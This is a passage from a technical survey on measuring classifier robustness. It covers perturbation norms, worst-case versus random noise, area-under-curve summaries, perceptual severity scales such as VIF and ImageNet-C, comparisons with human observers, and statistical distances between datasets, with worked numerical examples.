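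The ranking of classifiers can also change with the norm. Göpfert and colleagues showed that, for a single linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve horizontally, because the formula for m divides every sample's value by the same constant. But the amount of stretching depends on the classifier's weights. A classifier with weights (1, 0) has the same curve under ℓ₂ and ℓ∞, while the curve of one with weights (1, 1) shrinks by a factor of √2 under ℓ∞. Two curves that cross under one norm may therefore not cross under the other.

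When the decision boundary is curved, changing the norm can change even the shape of a single accuracy curve. In one of their examples, all the samples are at ℓ₂ distance 1 from a parabola, so accuracy falls from 100% to zero in one step under ℓ₂. It falls in several steps under ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ because the samples' distances from the parabola vary under those norms.

A perturbation's ℓ∞ size is never larger than its ℓ₁ or ℓ₂ size, so a model's accuracy under ℓ∞ at some ε is a lower bound on its accuracy under ℓ₁ or ℓ₂ at the same ε. This bound is weak in practice. Resistance to ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 guarantees resistance to ℓ₂ perturbations only up to about 0.031, whereas the usual ℓ₂ test size on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. When Scionis and colleagues ranked models by the area under their curves, the best of the 20 CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ came 16th under ℓ₂. Another model, trained to resist ℓ₁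 perturbations, came first under ℓ₁ and 16th under ℓ∞.

### When a perturbation is too large

The curve assumes that the correct label stays the same at every ε, which cannot be true. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey.

The distance between classes gives a more precise limit on perturbation size. Let D be the smallest distance between two samples with different correct labels. If perturbations can be as large as D/2, a perturbation of either sample can reach the point halfway between them. A classifier can give that point only one label, so it must fail on at least one of the two samples. Risse and colleagues put the limit higher, at D, where a perturbation can turn one sample into the other.

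In test data, Risse and colleagues measured smallest ℓ∞ distances of 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. The corresponding limits are 0.44, 0.135 and 0.035. A test at ε = 0.3, which is common for MNIST, would be far too strict for the traffic signs.

The usual test sizes are below these limits. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that the distance between classes in four image datasets was three to seven times the usual ε. A classifier can therefore be both accurate and robust at those sizes, so a low score is due to the model. But the measurement is sensitive to bad data. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the researchers had to remove three of 73,257 images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels, to get a meaningful minimum distance of 0.094.

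*Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) uses D/2 as the perturbation size, which gives each dataset its own ε without requiring a judgement about what people can see. But D/2 is only an upper limit. It depends on the closest pair in the sample, and a larger sample may contain a closer one. A perturbation smaller than D/2 may also remove the detail that identifies an object without making the image resemble any other in the dataset. Measures based on human perception address that problem more directly.

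### Random and worst-case perturbations

Random noise usually has to be much larger than a worst-case perturbation to cause an error. Suppose a sample is at ℓ₂ distance m from a flat decision boundary. The worst-case perturbation goes straight towards the boundary and has length m. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly parallel to the boundary. A random step of length t in d dimensions typically moves the sample only about t/√d towards or away from the boundary, so the step must be roughly √d × m long to cross it. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.

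*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved that the same relation holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough, and found that it described real image networks well. The paper also analysed an intermediate case, where the perturbation is the worst one within a random subspace of m′ dimensions. The necessary perturbation is then about √(d/m′) times as large as in the worst case. If the subspace has 1% as many dimensions as the input, that is only ten times as large, however large d is. Mostly random noise can therefore still be dangerous if a small part of it is chosen to do harm.

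The exact factor depends on how often the noise has to cause an error. In a linear example with 2,500 dimensions, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found that random noise had to be at least 15 times larger than the worst-case perturbation. This is less than √2,500 = 50, partly because noise counts as too large once it has a 1% chance of changing the prediction.

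Random and worst-case results therefore need separate curves, even when both use ℓ₂. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image produces a perturbation of ℓ₂ size about 5.5. This is 11 times the usual worst-case test size and well above half the smallest ℓ₂ distance between classes, which is 1.8. Yet the object usually remains recognisable, because random noise is very unlikely to point towards another class. The limit D/2 is much too cautious for random noise in many dimensions.

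A model that resists random perturbations may do badly on worst-case ones, and vice versa. In *Robustness between the worst and average case*, Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021) put both on a single scale using the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. For each sample, they took the loss L over random perturbations within ε and computed (E[L^q])^(1/q), where E is the average. With q = 1, this is the ordinary average loss. As q grows, larger losses get more weight, and in the limit only the worst case counts. The table gives the results for three CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.03, where lower values are better.

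| Training method | q = 1 (random) | q = 10 | q = 100 | Worst case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 18.142 |
| With random perturbations | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 14.240 |
| With worst-case perturbations | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 1.411 |

The model trained on worst-case perturbations has the highest loss under random noise and by far the lowest in the worst case. Its loss is already lower than the standard model's at q = 10, but it drops below that of the model trained on random perturbations only somewhere between q = 10 and q = 100. Which model to choose depends on whether the evaluator expects an attacker or ordinary noise.

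Ranking individual samples by the size of their smallest harmful perturbation can also put them in the wrong order of robustness. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) compares this size with the probability that realistic noise would change the prediction. The two measures can disagree because one sample may be close to the decision boundary in only one unlikely direction, while another is further away but nearly surrounded by it. Scher and Trügler drew 10,000 random perturbations for each test sample in two small tabular datasets and found that the measures ranked the samples differently. Their method needs a model of the noise for each application, and sometimes for each sample, as when a temperature sensor is less accurate in hot weather.

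### Summarising a curve in one number

Evaluators often want to rank models by one number, and the area under the curve seems to avoid choosing an ε. But it depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. Suppose the axis runs from 0 to 1. Model A has an accuracy of 0.9 up to 0.5 and 0.5 beyond it, while model B has 0.72 throughout. The areas are

A: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70  
B: 0.72 × 1 = 0.72,

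so B is ahead. Now replace each distance by its square root, as an evaluator would by plotting the standard deviation of noise instead of its variance. A's accuracy now drops at √0.5 ≈ 0.707, and the areas become

A: 0.9 × 0.707 + 0.5 × 0.293 ≈ 0.78  
B: 0.72 × 1 = 0.72.

A is now ahead, although neither model has changed and the test data are the same.

Ranking A and B by tolerated distance avoids this problem. If the required accuracy is 0.7, A fails at 0.5 on the first scale and at 0.707 on the second, while B meets the requirement along the whole axis on both. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the distances also preserves the order of the tolerated distances, but it can change their ratios, so "twice as robust" on one scale may be "1.4 times as robust" on another. The result does not carry over to a different norm, because changing the norm can change the order of the perturbations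 themselves.

The ranking of the models by tolerated distance still depends on the requirement. If it were 0.8 instead of 0.7, B would fail at distance zero and A would be the better model. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* found the same pattern in CIFAR-10 models. The ordinary model was best when the required accuracy was above about 95%. Between 85% and 95%, a model trained against ℓ₂ perturbations of 0.25 was best, and at lower requirements, models trained against larger perturbations were best.

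The paper's proposed summary number counts only the area up to the tolerated distance, so it ignores accuracy too low to be useful. But the square root can still reverse a ranking based on this area. With a requirement of 0.4, the whole curves of models A and B would count, and their order would reverse as before.

Scionis and colleagues divide the area under each model's curve by the area under the curve of an ideal model, which resists perturbations of each image as well as the best model in the comparison. Dividing every area by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. The index therefore doesn't require choosing a single ε but still depends on scale, and adding a model to the comparison can change its value.

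Levene and Harris's index rescales two curves vertically, then measures the fraction of the horizontal axis where one is below the other. Their breast-cancer classifier is more robust than their heart-disease classifier over 67% of the axis, which shows the noise level σ. Plotting √σ instead would reduce this to 43%, making the heart-disease classifier more robust by this index.

Their fitted curves also explain why the knee is a poor substitute for a requirement. They fit each curve with a Gompertz function,

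y = L + (U − L) exp(−exp(−b(x − c))),

where L and U are the lowest and highest levels, b sets the steepness and c is the point of fastest growth. The knees they report are where this function's slope increases fastest. That is always when the curve has risen about 7% of the way from L to U, except in two cases where the point would be below zero and they set it to zero. For the cancer-death network, U is 242 times the noise-free error, which is why the error at the knee is already so large. The fitted curve reaches only about 94 times the noise-free error at σ = 1, the end of the tested range, so the position of the knee also depends on a ceiling that nobody observed.

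Averaging accuracy over perturbation sizes makes sense when the evaluator knows how often each size occurs. If p(ε) is the probability density of size ε in deployment, the expected accuracy is ∫ A(ε) p(ε) dε, where A(ε) is now the accuracy under random perturbations of that size. Changing the scale does not affect this number, because the density changes to match. The plain area assumes that every size on the axis is equally likely, and relabeling the axis changes that assumption. For sensor noise, the evaluator may be able to measure p(ε). An attacker chooses the size, so for worst-case perturbations it is safer to report the tolerated distance, along with the norm and the required accuracy. If the curve comes from a search, that distance is an upper estimate, because a better search might find smaller perturbations that cause errors.

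## Measuring perturbation size by its effect on human perception

A norm measures how much an image's pixel values changed, which can be a poor guide to how much harder the image is to recognise. For blur, fog or sensor noise, an evaluator may prefer a scale based on how much a person can still see. Such a scale also lets the evaluator compare the model with people at the same level of degradation.

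### Severity levels in ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which has 15 corruptions with five severity levels each. The levels are settings of each corruption's own parameter, such as the amount of noise or the radius of the blur, and are not based on measurements of human perception. Because these parameters have no common unit, level 3 noise and level 3 blur may not be equally strong.

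Model errors suggest that severity levels are not comparable across types of corruption. AlexNet, an early neural network, misclassified 43.5% of the unchanged images. Its error averaged over the five levels was 88.6% under Gaussian noise, 82.0% under defocus blur and 56.5% under brightness changes. Even corruptions that look much the same can differ in their effect. *SwordBench* (2026) found that CLIP's accuracy dropped visibly from level 3 under Gaussian noise but only from level 4 under shot noise. The benchmark leaves out level 5 because the object is often no longer visible.

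The same parameter value can also make an object harder to see in one image and easier to see in another. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a corruption doubles them and caps the results at 1. In a bright image, an object at 0.6 against a background at 0.8 disappears, because both become 1. In a dark image, an object at 0.1 against a background at 0.2 becomes easier to see, because the values become 0.2 and 0.4.

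*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images, using 42 corruptions at low, middle and high severity. Reducing the brightness to a tenth lowered the average score of nine models on MMBench, a set of visual questions, by only 1.6 percentage points. The mildest glass blur, which imitates frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1 points. In two of the model families, glass blur lowered scores less as it became stronger.

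On MMBench, 30.2% of the combinations of model and corruption had at least one such reversal, where a weaker level reduced accuracy more than a stronger one. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set that depends less on the images, 56.1% did. Many of the MMMU-Pro reversals may be due to chance, because the sample had only 532 questions and most drops were no more than one percentage point, or about five questions. The steady decline in the harm from glass blur is less likely to be due to chance.

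### Visual change as the horizontal axis

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, replaced the parameter with a measure of how much each image has visibly deteriorated. They define the visual change between an original image x and its corrupted version x′ as

v = max(0, 1 − VIF(x, x′)).

Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the information a person could extract from the original image is still available in the corrupted one. It describes both images by wavelet coefficients, which record detail at different positions and scales. It models corruption as weakening these coefficients and adding noise, and represents the limits of human vision as further noise.

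A simplified case with one Gaussian coefficient shows how this puts blur and noise on the same scale. If the coefficient has variance s, the corruption multiplies it by g and adds noise of variance n, and human vision adds noise of variance e, then the available information in bits is

½ log₂(1 + g²s / (n + e)).

With s = 15 and e = 1, the original image provides 2 bits. Adding noise with n = 4 and blurring with g² = 0.2 each leave 1 bit, so both corruptions have a VIF of 0.5 and a visual change of 0.5. Raising the contrast until g² = 4.2 gives 3 bits and a VIF of 1.5. The formula for v then sets the visual change to zero because the image has become clearer, so zero on this axis does not always mean that the image is unchanged.

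To draw a model's curve for one corruption, Shen and colleagues follow these steps:

1. Choose an image at random, choose a parameter value uniformly from the corruption's range, apply the corruption and calculate v.
2. Repeat this to get 50,000 corrupted images, and sort them into 40 groups by visual change.
3. Calculate the model's accuracy in each group that has enough images.
4. Fit a smooth curve that never rises, starting from the accuracy on unchanged images.
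5. Take the area under the curve from v = 0 to v = 1.

Grouping by v solves the problem of bright and dark images, because the same parameter value can put them in different groups. Unequal group sizes do not bias the area, but estimates for small groups are less certain. The area weights every degree of visual change equally, but Shen and colleagues note that an evaluator can use other weights, for example to emphasise heavy snow for a system that will work in the Arctic.

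They draw a second curve that shows how often the model gives the same answer before and after the corruption. It doesn't require correct labels, so an evaluator can use it on unlabelled images from deployment.

The method has some weaknesses. Some images deteriorate faster than others as the parameter increases, so the mix of images can change along the axis, which may cause part of a fall in accuracy. A curve that never rises would also hide a pattern like the one Saxena and colleagues found for glass blur.

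### How much of the range ImageNet-C covers

Shen and colleagues compared their test sets with ImageNet-C on the nine corruptions they share. They counted each of the 40 groups as covered if it contained at least 20 images.

| Corruption | Range covered by ImageNet-C | Range covered by the new test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4% | 97.4% |
| Defocus blur | 53.8% | 92.3% |
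| Shot noise | 46.2% | 59.0% |
| Frost | 43.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6% | 87.2% |
| Impulse noise | 38.5% | 64.1% |
| Motion blur | 33.3% | 97.4% |
| Glass blur | 33.3% | 94.9% |

The new sets cover shot noise and impulse noise less well. Both types of noise grow exponentially with their parameters, so uniform sampling produces few mild examples, and estimates for mild noise have to rely more on the fitted curve.

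ImageNet-C has almost no Gaussian-noise images with a visual change below 0.5, which affects comparisons between models. Two versions of a classifier called NoisyMix had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's noisy images, but one had a larger area under the full curve of accuracy against visual change. Another pair of models ranked in opposite orders on the two measures. An evaluator who only cares about heavy noise could reasonably prefer the ImageNet-C result, but evaluating a system that usually encounters light noise requires the part of the curve below 0.5.

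### Comparing models with people

To measure how well people recognize the same images, Shen and colleagues recruited 7,718 participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The researchers used 14 corruptions: the nine in the table, four from an image-editing library and one from an earlier study of human vision. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 categories, such as "dog" or "boat". They gave about 70,000 answers for corrupted images and 50,000 for originals. The researchers converted the answers of 21 models, which choose among 1,000 classes, to the same 16 categories.

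They summarise the comparison with two indices. Let A_h and A_m be the areas under the human and model curves. Let H be the area between the curves where people are ahead, and M the area between them where the model is ahead. The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) and the Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) are

HMRI = 1 − H / A_h  
MRSI = M / A_m.

Suppose people score 0.9 up to a visual change of 0.8 and 0.2 beyond it, while a model scores 0.8 and 0.4 over the same ranges. Then

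A_h = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76  
A_m = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.72  
H = 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08  
M = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04,

so HMRI is about 0.89 and MRSI about 0.06. The model's lead on badly damaged images does not raise its HMRI, so it cannot make up for errors on images that people find easy. An HMRI of 1 means that the model is at least as good as the average participant at every degree of visual change. Both indices are based on areas, so they depend on the scale of the horizontal axis, as the area under a single curve does.

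No model had an HMRI of 1 for accuracy under Gaussian noise. The three best models were more accurate than people only when the visual change exceeded 0.85, where little of the image is left to see. Their HMRI for consistency was 1, meaning they kept their original answers at least as often as people did. The largest gaps in accuracy were for blur. An ordinary ResNet-50's HMRI for glass blur rose from 0.57 to 0.77 after further training on corrupted images. This shows that the model can learn to handle this kind of corruption, but not that it would be more accurate on an unfamiliar one.

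The human results can also be used to check VIF, because the human curves for all 14 corruptions would coincide if equal visual change always made images equally hard for people to recognise. The curves for the four kinds of noise did not differ significantly, nor did those for five kinds of blur, but curves for dissimilar corruptions began to fall at different points and had different slopes. VIF therefore makes similar corruptions comparable, but images with a visual change of 0.7 from noise may still be easier or harder for people to recognise than images with the same change from frost. Drawing a separate curve for each corruption is safer than pooling them.

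Models can perform differently on corruptions that people find equivalent. Above a visual change of 0.8, they performed better on images with uniform noise than on images with Gaussian noise. An evaluator can reuse human results for a similar corruption, which saves hours of testing people, but still has to test the model on each corruption.

### Limits of a human scale

VIF works only for changes to pixels that resemble local weakening plus noise. It is unsuitable for rotations, shifts and other geometric changes, which move the content but leave it intact, and for changes in the scene, such as snow covering an object. *CNS-Bench* produces scene changes with an image generator and an adjustable weight that controls how strongly an effect such as snow appears. It records each image's failure point, the smallest weight at which a classifier makes an error. But the weight is a setting of the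 generator, so snow and fog at the same weight may not look equally strong. A large weight can also erase the object. In a hand-labelled sample, the benchmark's automatic filter caught 88% of the images where this happened and wrongly removed 12% of the usable ones.

A human scale also requires a task that people can do. Most crowd workers cannot diagnose chest X-rays, so radiologists would have to provide the human curve. Even VIF could mislead in that case, because a slight blur might hide a small nodule while preserving nearly all the visual information in the rest of the image. Data such as tables of blood measurements and molecular fingerprints need a different scale, because nobody can recognise the right answer from them in 200 milliseconds.

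Even for photographs, "human performance" depends on who takes part and how long they look. Shen and colleagues showed each image for only 200 milliseconds to limit repeated processing by the brain, which they considered a fairer comparison with a neural network. No model matched their average participant across the whole range of Gaussian noise. In their laboratory test of artificial distortions, Li and colleagues allowed 2.5 seconds per image and paid bonuses for good results. The best models kept up with people in this test, even though longer viewing should help people. The two studies used different models and distortions, so they do not show how much viewing time matters. A claim that a model has "human-level robustness" should therefore specify the people, the viewing time and the corruptions.

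### Other measures of image similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares patterns of brightness and contrast in small regions of two images, and equals 1 when the images are identical. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) used it to set the severity of new corruptions, such as blur that depends on each object's distance from the camera. Where an older benchmark had a corresponding corruption, each new severity level had the same average SSIM as the corresponding old level.

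Corruptions with equal SSIM can differ in visual strength. For *RobustSpring*, Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025) needed 20 corruptions of similar strength to test models that estimate motion and depth from video. They set SSIM to about 0.7 for most corruptions but about 0.2 for noise, because SSIM is more sensitive to noise than to blur, and noise at 0.7 would have looked too weak. They then checked these settings in a study with human viewers. Their robustness score measures how much a model's output changes and does not divide by perturbation size, so comparisons between corruptions depend on this adjustment.

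Learned perceptual distances compare the internal features that a neural network computes from each image. The best known is LPIPS. These distances may cover more kinds of change than VIF, including changes in texture, but Shen and colleagues avoided them because the distances' reliability may depend unpredictably on the network's training data.

*An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) compared LPIPS with two other measures on ImageNet-C and found that LPIPS reacted too little to fog and changes in contrast, in the researchers' subjective judgement. They suggested that this happened because LPIPS takes its features from a classifier, which should ignore changes in lighting. A multi-scale version of SSIM had a different bias, reacting more strongly to zooming than the other two measures. If the network behind a learned distance resembles the model under test,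 the distance may also understate changes that both networks ignore.

A scale that agrees with human judgement does not necessarily predict when a model will fail. Drenkow and Unberath (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness*, compared four automatic quality scores with the accuracy of three classifiers on ImageNet-C. Across the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, the strength of the rank correlation between score and accuracy ranged from 0.01 to 0.43. The scores were little better than chance at predicting whether a classifier would be right about an individual image. These scores use only the corrupted image, whereas VIF also uses the original, so the experiment does not test VIF directly. Drenkow and Unberath argue that both types of score have the same underlying problem, which is that a score and a classifier may depend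 on different features of the image and so may not deteriorate together.

### Setting severity by a reference model's accuracy

Evaluators can also put different corruptions on one scale by measuring how much each one harms a chosen reference model. To summarise results, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's errors over the five levels of a corruption, divide by AlexNet's total for the same levels, and average the ratios over all 15 corruptions. This gives more weight to corruptions on which AlexNet makes fewer errors. AlexNet's average error was 56.5% for brightness and 88.6% for Gaussian noise, so an extra percentage point of error on brightness adds about 1.6 times as much to the score as one on noise. Saxena and colleagues still used this kind of score in 2026, with the least accurate model on each of their two question sets as the reference. Because the references differ, scores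 on the two sets are not directly comparable.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, used reference models to choose perturbation sizes for comparing worst-case versions of changes such as snow, fog and warping. For each type and size of change, they recorded the best accuracy that a standard network achieved after adversarial training against that type. They then chose six sizes of each type whose accuracies were closest to those for six ℓ∞ sizes. For one type of striped noise, they chose from ten candidates between 6.25 and 3,200. They also limited the largest size so that the images would not confuse people.

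*RDumb* (2023) applies the idea to models that adapt while in use. To build its benchmark, it altered 5,000 images with pairs of corruptions at many severities and measured a ResNet-50's accuracy on each combination. The benchmark uses these measurements to move gradually from one corruption to another while keeping the ResNet-50's accuracy roughly constant. *RDumb++* (2026) still uses this benchmark. A reference model is appropriate here because the aim is to keep the starting difficulty steady and see whether adaptation helps.

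Using a reference model's accuracy as the horizontal axis of a robustness curve is circular. If the distance is d = 1 − A_R, where A_R is the reference model's accuracy, then the reference model's own curve is the line A_R = 1 − d for every corruption, whatever the model's strengths and weaknesses. Models that make mistakes similar to the reference model's will have curves close to that line.

The circularity also affects conclusions about other models. Suppose the reference model scores 50% in light fog and 50% in heavy noise, so both are at distance 0.5. A new model that scores 80% in the fog and 50% in the noise would seem especially robust to fog, even though the reference model may be unusually bad at fog that people hardly notice. If a different reference model also scored 80% in the fog, the same foggy images would be at distance 0.2, and the new model's result would look ordinary.

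Comparing sets of corruptions that are equally hard for a baseline model can show whether an improvement is specific to certain corruptions. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) compared ImageNet-C with a set of ten other corruptions on which an ordinary model had almost the same average error (58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the other set). Training on images with altered artistic styles reduced the error by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.9 points on the other set. The two sets need to be equally hard for the ordinary model, but they can be at different distances from the original images.

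## Measuring the distance between two datasets

With naturally shifted data, an evaluator has to compare whole datasets. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues, 2023) reviews 118 ways to do this. Some common measures reflect how easily one could tell which dataset a sample came from, while others reflect how far the samples would have to move to turn one dataset into the other.

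A small example shows how the measures differ. Suppose the average brightness of an X-ray, measured in standard deviations, is normally distributed with mean 0 in the training data and mean 1 in the test data, and with standard deviation 1 in both. Call the training distribution P and the test distribution Q, with densities p and q.

### Telling two datasets apart

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event A:

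TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx.

In the example, the event is a brightness above 0.5. Its probability is 30.9% in the training data and 69.1% in the test data, so the total variation is 0.383. The maximum is 1, although some authors use a definition that is twice as large, which makes the maximum 2.

This formula is useless when applied directly to samples of continuous data. Two such samples almost never share an exact value, so the result is 1 even if both come from the same distribution.

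Evaluators therefore usually train a classifier to tell the datasets apart. They mix equal numbers of samples from each, train on one part of the mixture and measure accuracy on the rest. The best possible classifier has an accuracy of (1 + TV)/2, which is 69.1% in the example. The proxy A-distance, as *The Data Representativeness Criterion* (2020) defines it, puts the classifier's error e on a scale from 0 to 2:

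d_A = 2(1 − 2e).

For the best classifier this is twice the total variation, or 0.766. Real classifiers often do worse. In *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024) tested a neural network on two distributions that the best possible classifier can tell apart with 65% accuracy. With too few training samples or hidden units, the network scored about 50%, as if the distributions were the same. Low accuracy can therefore mean that the datasets are similar or that the classifier is poor.

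The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Brown and colleagues suggested for the horizontal axis, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the densities:

KL(P‖Q) = ∫ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)) dx.

The divergence is 0.5 in the example. Swapping P and Q usually changes the value, though not here. To estimate the divergence, the evaluator needs the ratio of the densities at each point, which is difficult to obtain with many columns or few samples. *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Quantifying the Similarity of Numeric Datasets* (Stolte, Rahnenführer and Bommert, 2026) reports that estimating a symmetric version of this divergence caused numerical problems in some simulations, at worst in all 500 repetitions.

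The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions, which give the share of samples at or below each value:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is easy to compute but works on only one column at a time. In the example it equals the total variation, 0.383, because the two densities cross only once. It is less sensitive than total variation to changes in spread. If the test data had the same mean as the training data, 0, but twice the standard deviation, total variation would be 0.32 and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance only 0.16.

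The name "Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance" sometimes refers to a different quantity. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (Tonguz and Taschin, 2025) compares how vehicles at an intersection divide among eight traffic movements, but its formula takes the largest difference in any one movement's share instead of the largest cumulative difference. Suppose four movements have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% in the training data and 30%, 20%, 30% and 20% in the test data. The largest difference in a share is 10 percentage points, while the largest cumulative difference is 20. The cumulative version also depends on the order of the categories, and traffic movements have no natural order.

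A distance based on the largest single difference can leave out many small ones. At a distance of 0.02 on Tonguz and Taschin's scale, the differences across all eight movements added up to 12%. When the distance was six times as large, at 0.12, the total had only doubled.

### Measuring how far the data have moved

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that samples must move to turn one distribution into the other. In its general form,

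W_q(P, Q) = (min E[‖X − Y‖^q])^(1/q),

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing samples X from P with samples Y from Q. Wasserstein-2 sets q = 2. In the example it is 1, because every X-ray has to become brighter by 1.

With a single column, the best pairing matches the sorted samples in order. The values 0, 1 and 4 pair with 1, 2 and 5, so each value moves by 1. With more columns, finding the best pairing exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of samples. The sliced Wasserstein distance avoids this by projecting the data onto many random lines, computing the distance on each line and averaging the results.

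Energy distance compares the typical distance between the datasets with the typical distances within them:

E(P, Q) = 2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖,

where X and X′ are independent samples from P, and Y and Y′ from Q. It is 0.54 in the example. The last two terms are essential. *Wireless Dataset Similarity* (2026) also lists the plain average distance over all pairs from two datasets, but this is not zero when the datasets have the same distribution. For two sets of training X-rays in the example, it would be about 1.13.

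Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces distance with a similarity function k, called a kernel:

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)].

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), whose bandwidth σ sets how close two samples must be to count as similar. In the example, MMD² is 0.031 for σ = 0.1, 0.18 for σ = 1 and 0.010 for σ = 10. It is small at both extremes because the kernel treats almost all samples as dissimilar when σ is very small and as similar when σ is very large. A common rule sets σ to the median distance between samples in the combined data. Energy distance, which equals MMD² with the kernel −‖x − y‖ (*Distribution-Conditioned Transport*, 2026), has no bandwidth to set.

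The Fréchet distance between features uses only the mean μ and covariance Σ of each dataset:

F = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

For normal distributions this is the square of the Wasserstein-2 distance, so it is 1 in the example. The best-known version, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), takes its features from Inception, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The formula cannot detect a change that leaves the means and covariances the same, such as one cluster splitting into two. (Its name also has another meaning. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces both this distance and an unrelated-looking one between curves to work by the mathematician Maurice Fréchet.)

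### A small shift in many coordinates

Now suppose each sample has 10,000 independent coordinates, all with standard deviation 1, and every coordinate shifts by 0.1 in the test data. The table compares this with the original example. For MMD, the bandwidth is roughly the median distance between samples, which is 1 in the first case and 141 in the second.

| Measure | One coordinate shifted by 1 | 10,000 coordinates shifted by 0.1 |
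|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.383 | 0.9999994 |
| Accuracy of the best classifier | 69.1% | 99.99997% |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.5 | 50 |
| Largest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance on any coordinate | 0.383 | 0.040 |
| Wasserstein-2 | 1 | 10 |
| Sliced Wasserstein-2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Fréchet distance | 1 | 100 |
| Energy distance | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| MMD² | 0.18 | 0.003 |

The measures even rank shifts differently by size. From one coordinate, the best classifier would correctly identify which dataset an example came from only 52% of the time, but it can also add up all the coordinates. The sum has a mean of 0 in the training data and 1,000 in the test data, with a standard deviation of 100 in both, so the two distributions hardly overlap.

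Wasserstein-2 also adds up the small shifts, giving √(10,000 × 0.1²) = 10. But two samples from the same dataset are typically 141 apart, so 10 is small in comparison. Dividing the 10 by the square root of the number of coordinates gives 0.1, the shift in a typical coordinate. The sliced version also gives 0.1, because a random line is nearly perpendicular to the direction of the shift.

Neighbouring pixels are not independent. In the extreme case where all 10,000 coordinates are copies of one number, shifting each by 0.1 gives a total variation of only 0.04, because the extra copies do not help a classifier tell the two datasets apart. The Wasserstein-2 distance is still 10, because for a uniform shift it depends only on how far each coordinate moved. Total variation also depends on how the coordinates vary together.

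A distance can also miss a real difference between two datasets. Bischoff and colleagues shifted one coordinate by 1 and left up to 999 others unchanged, with 10,000 samples per dataset. Only the classifier consistently detected the shift as they added coordinates. The sliced Wasserstein distance missed it because its true value falls to about 0.03 with 1,000 coordinates, and MMD missed it at a fixed bandwidth. But the classifier was much slower, taking about 1,500 seconds for these experiments, compared with 80 for MMD and 1.5 for the sliced distance.

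### When datasets hardly overlap

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite if the first distribution can produce inputs that the second cannot. Suppose a model is trained on X-rays of adults and then used at a hospital where half the patients are children and the adults resemble those in the training data. The divergence from training to test data is log 2, or 0.69, because adults are half as common at the hospital as in the training data. The divergence from test to training data is infinite because the training distribution gives children zero probability. Total variation is 0.5 in both directions.

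An estimate may still be finite, for example because the evaluator added a small number to empty histogram bins. The estimate then depends mostly on that number. If the bin for children contains half the test patients, reducing the added probability from 0.001 to 0.000001 increases the divergence by about 3.5.

Total variation stays finite, but it reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the supports of the two distributions do not overlap, however far apart they are. Shifting the mean brightness by 10 standard deviations gives a total variation of 0.9999994, and shifting it by 100 adds at most 0.0000006. The Wasserstein distance rises from 10 to 100 standard deviations between the same two shifts.

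Rafferty and Rajan's classifier told four public datasets of real X-rays apart almost perfectly, so a distance measure based on classifier accuracy would put any two of them close to the maximum distance and could hardly rank them by distance.

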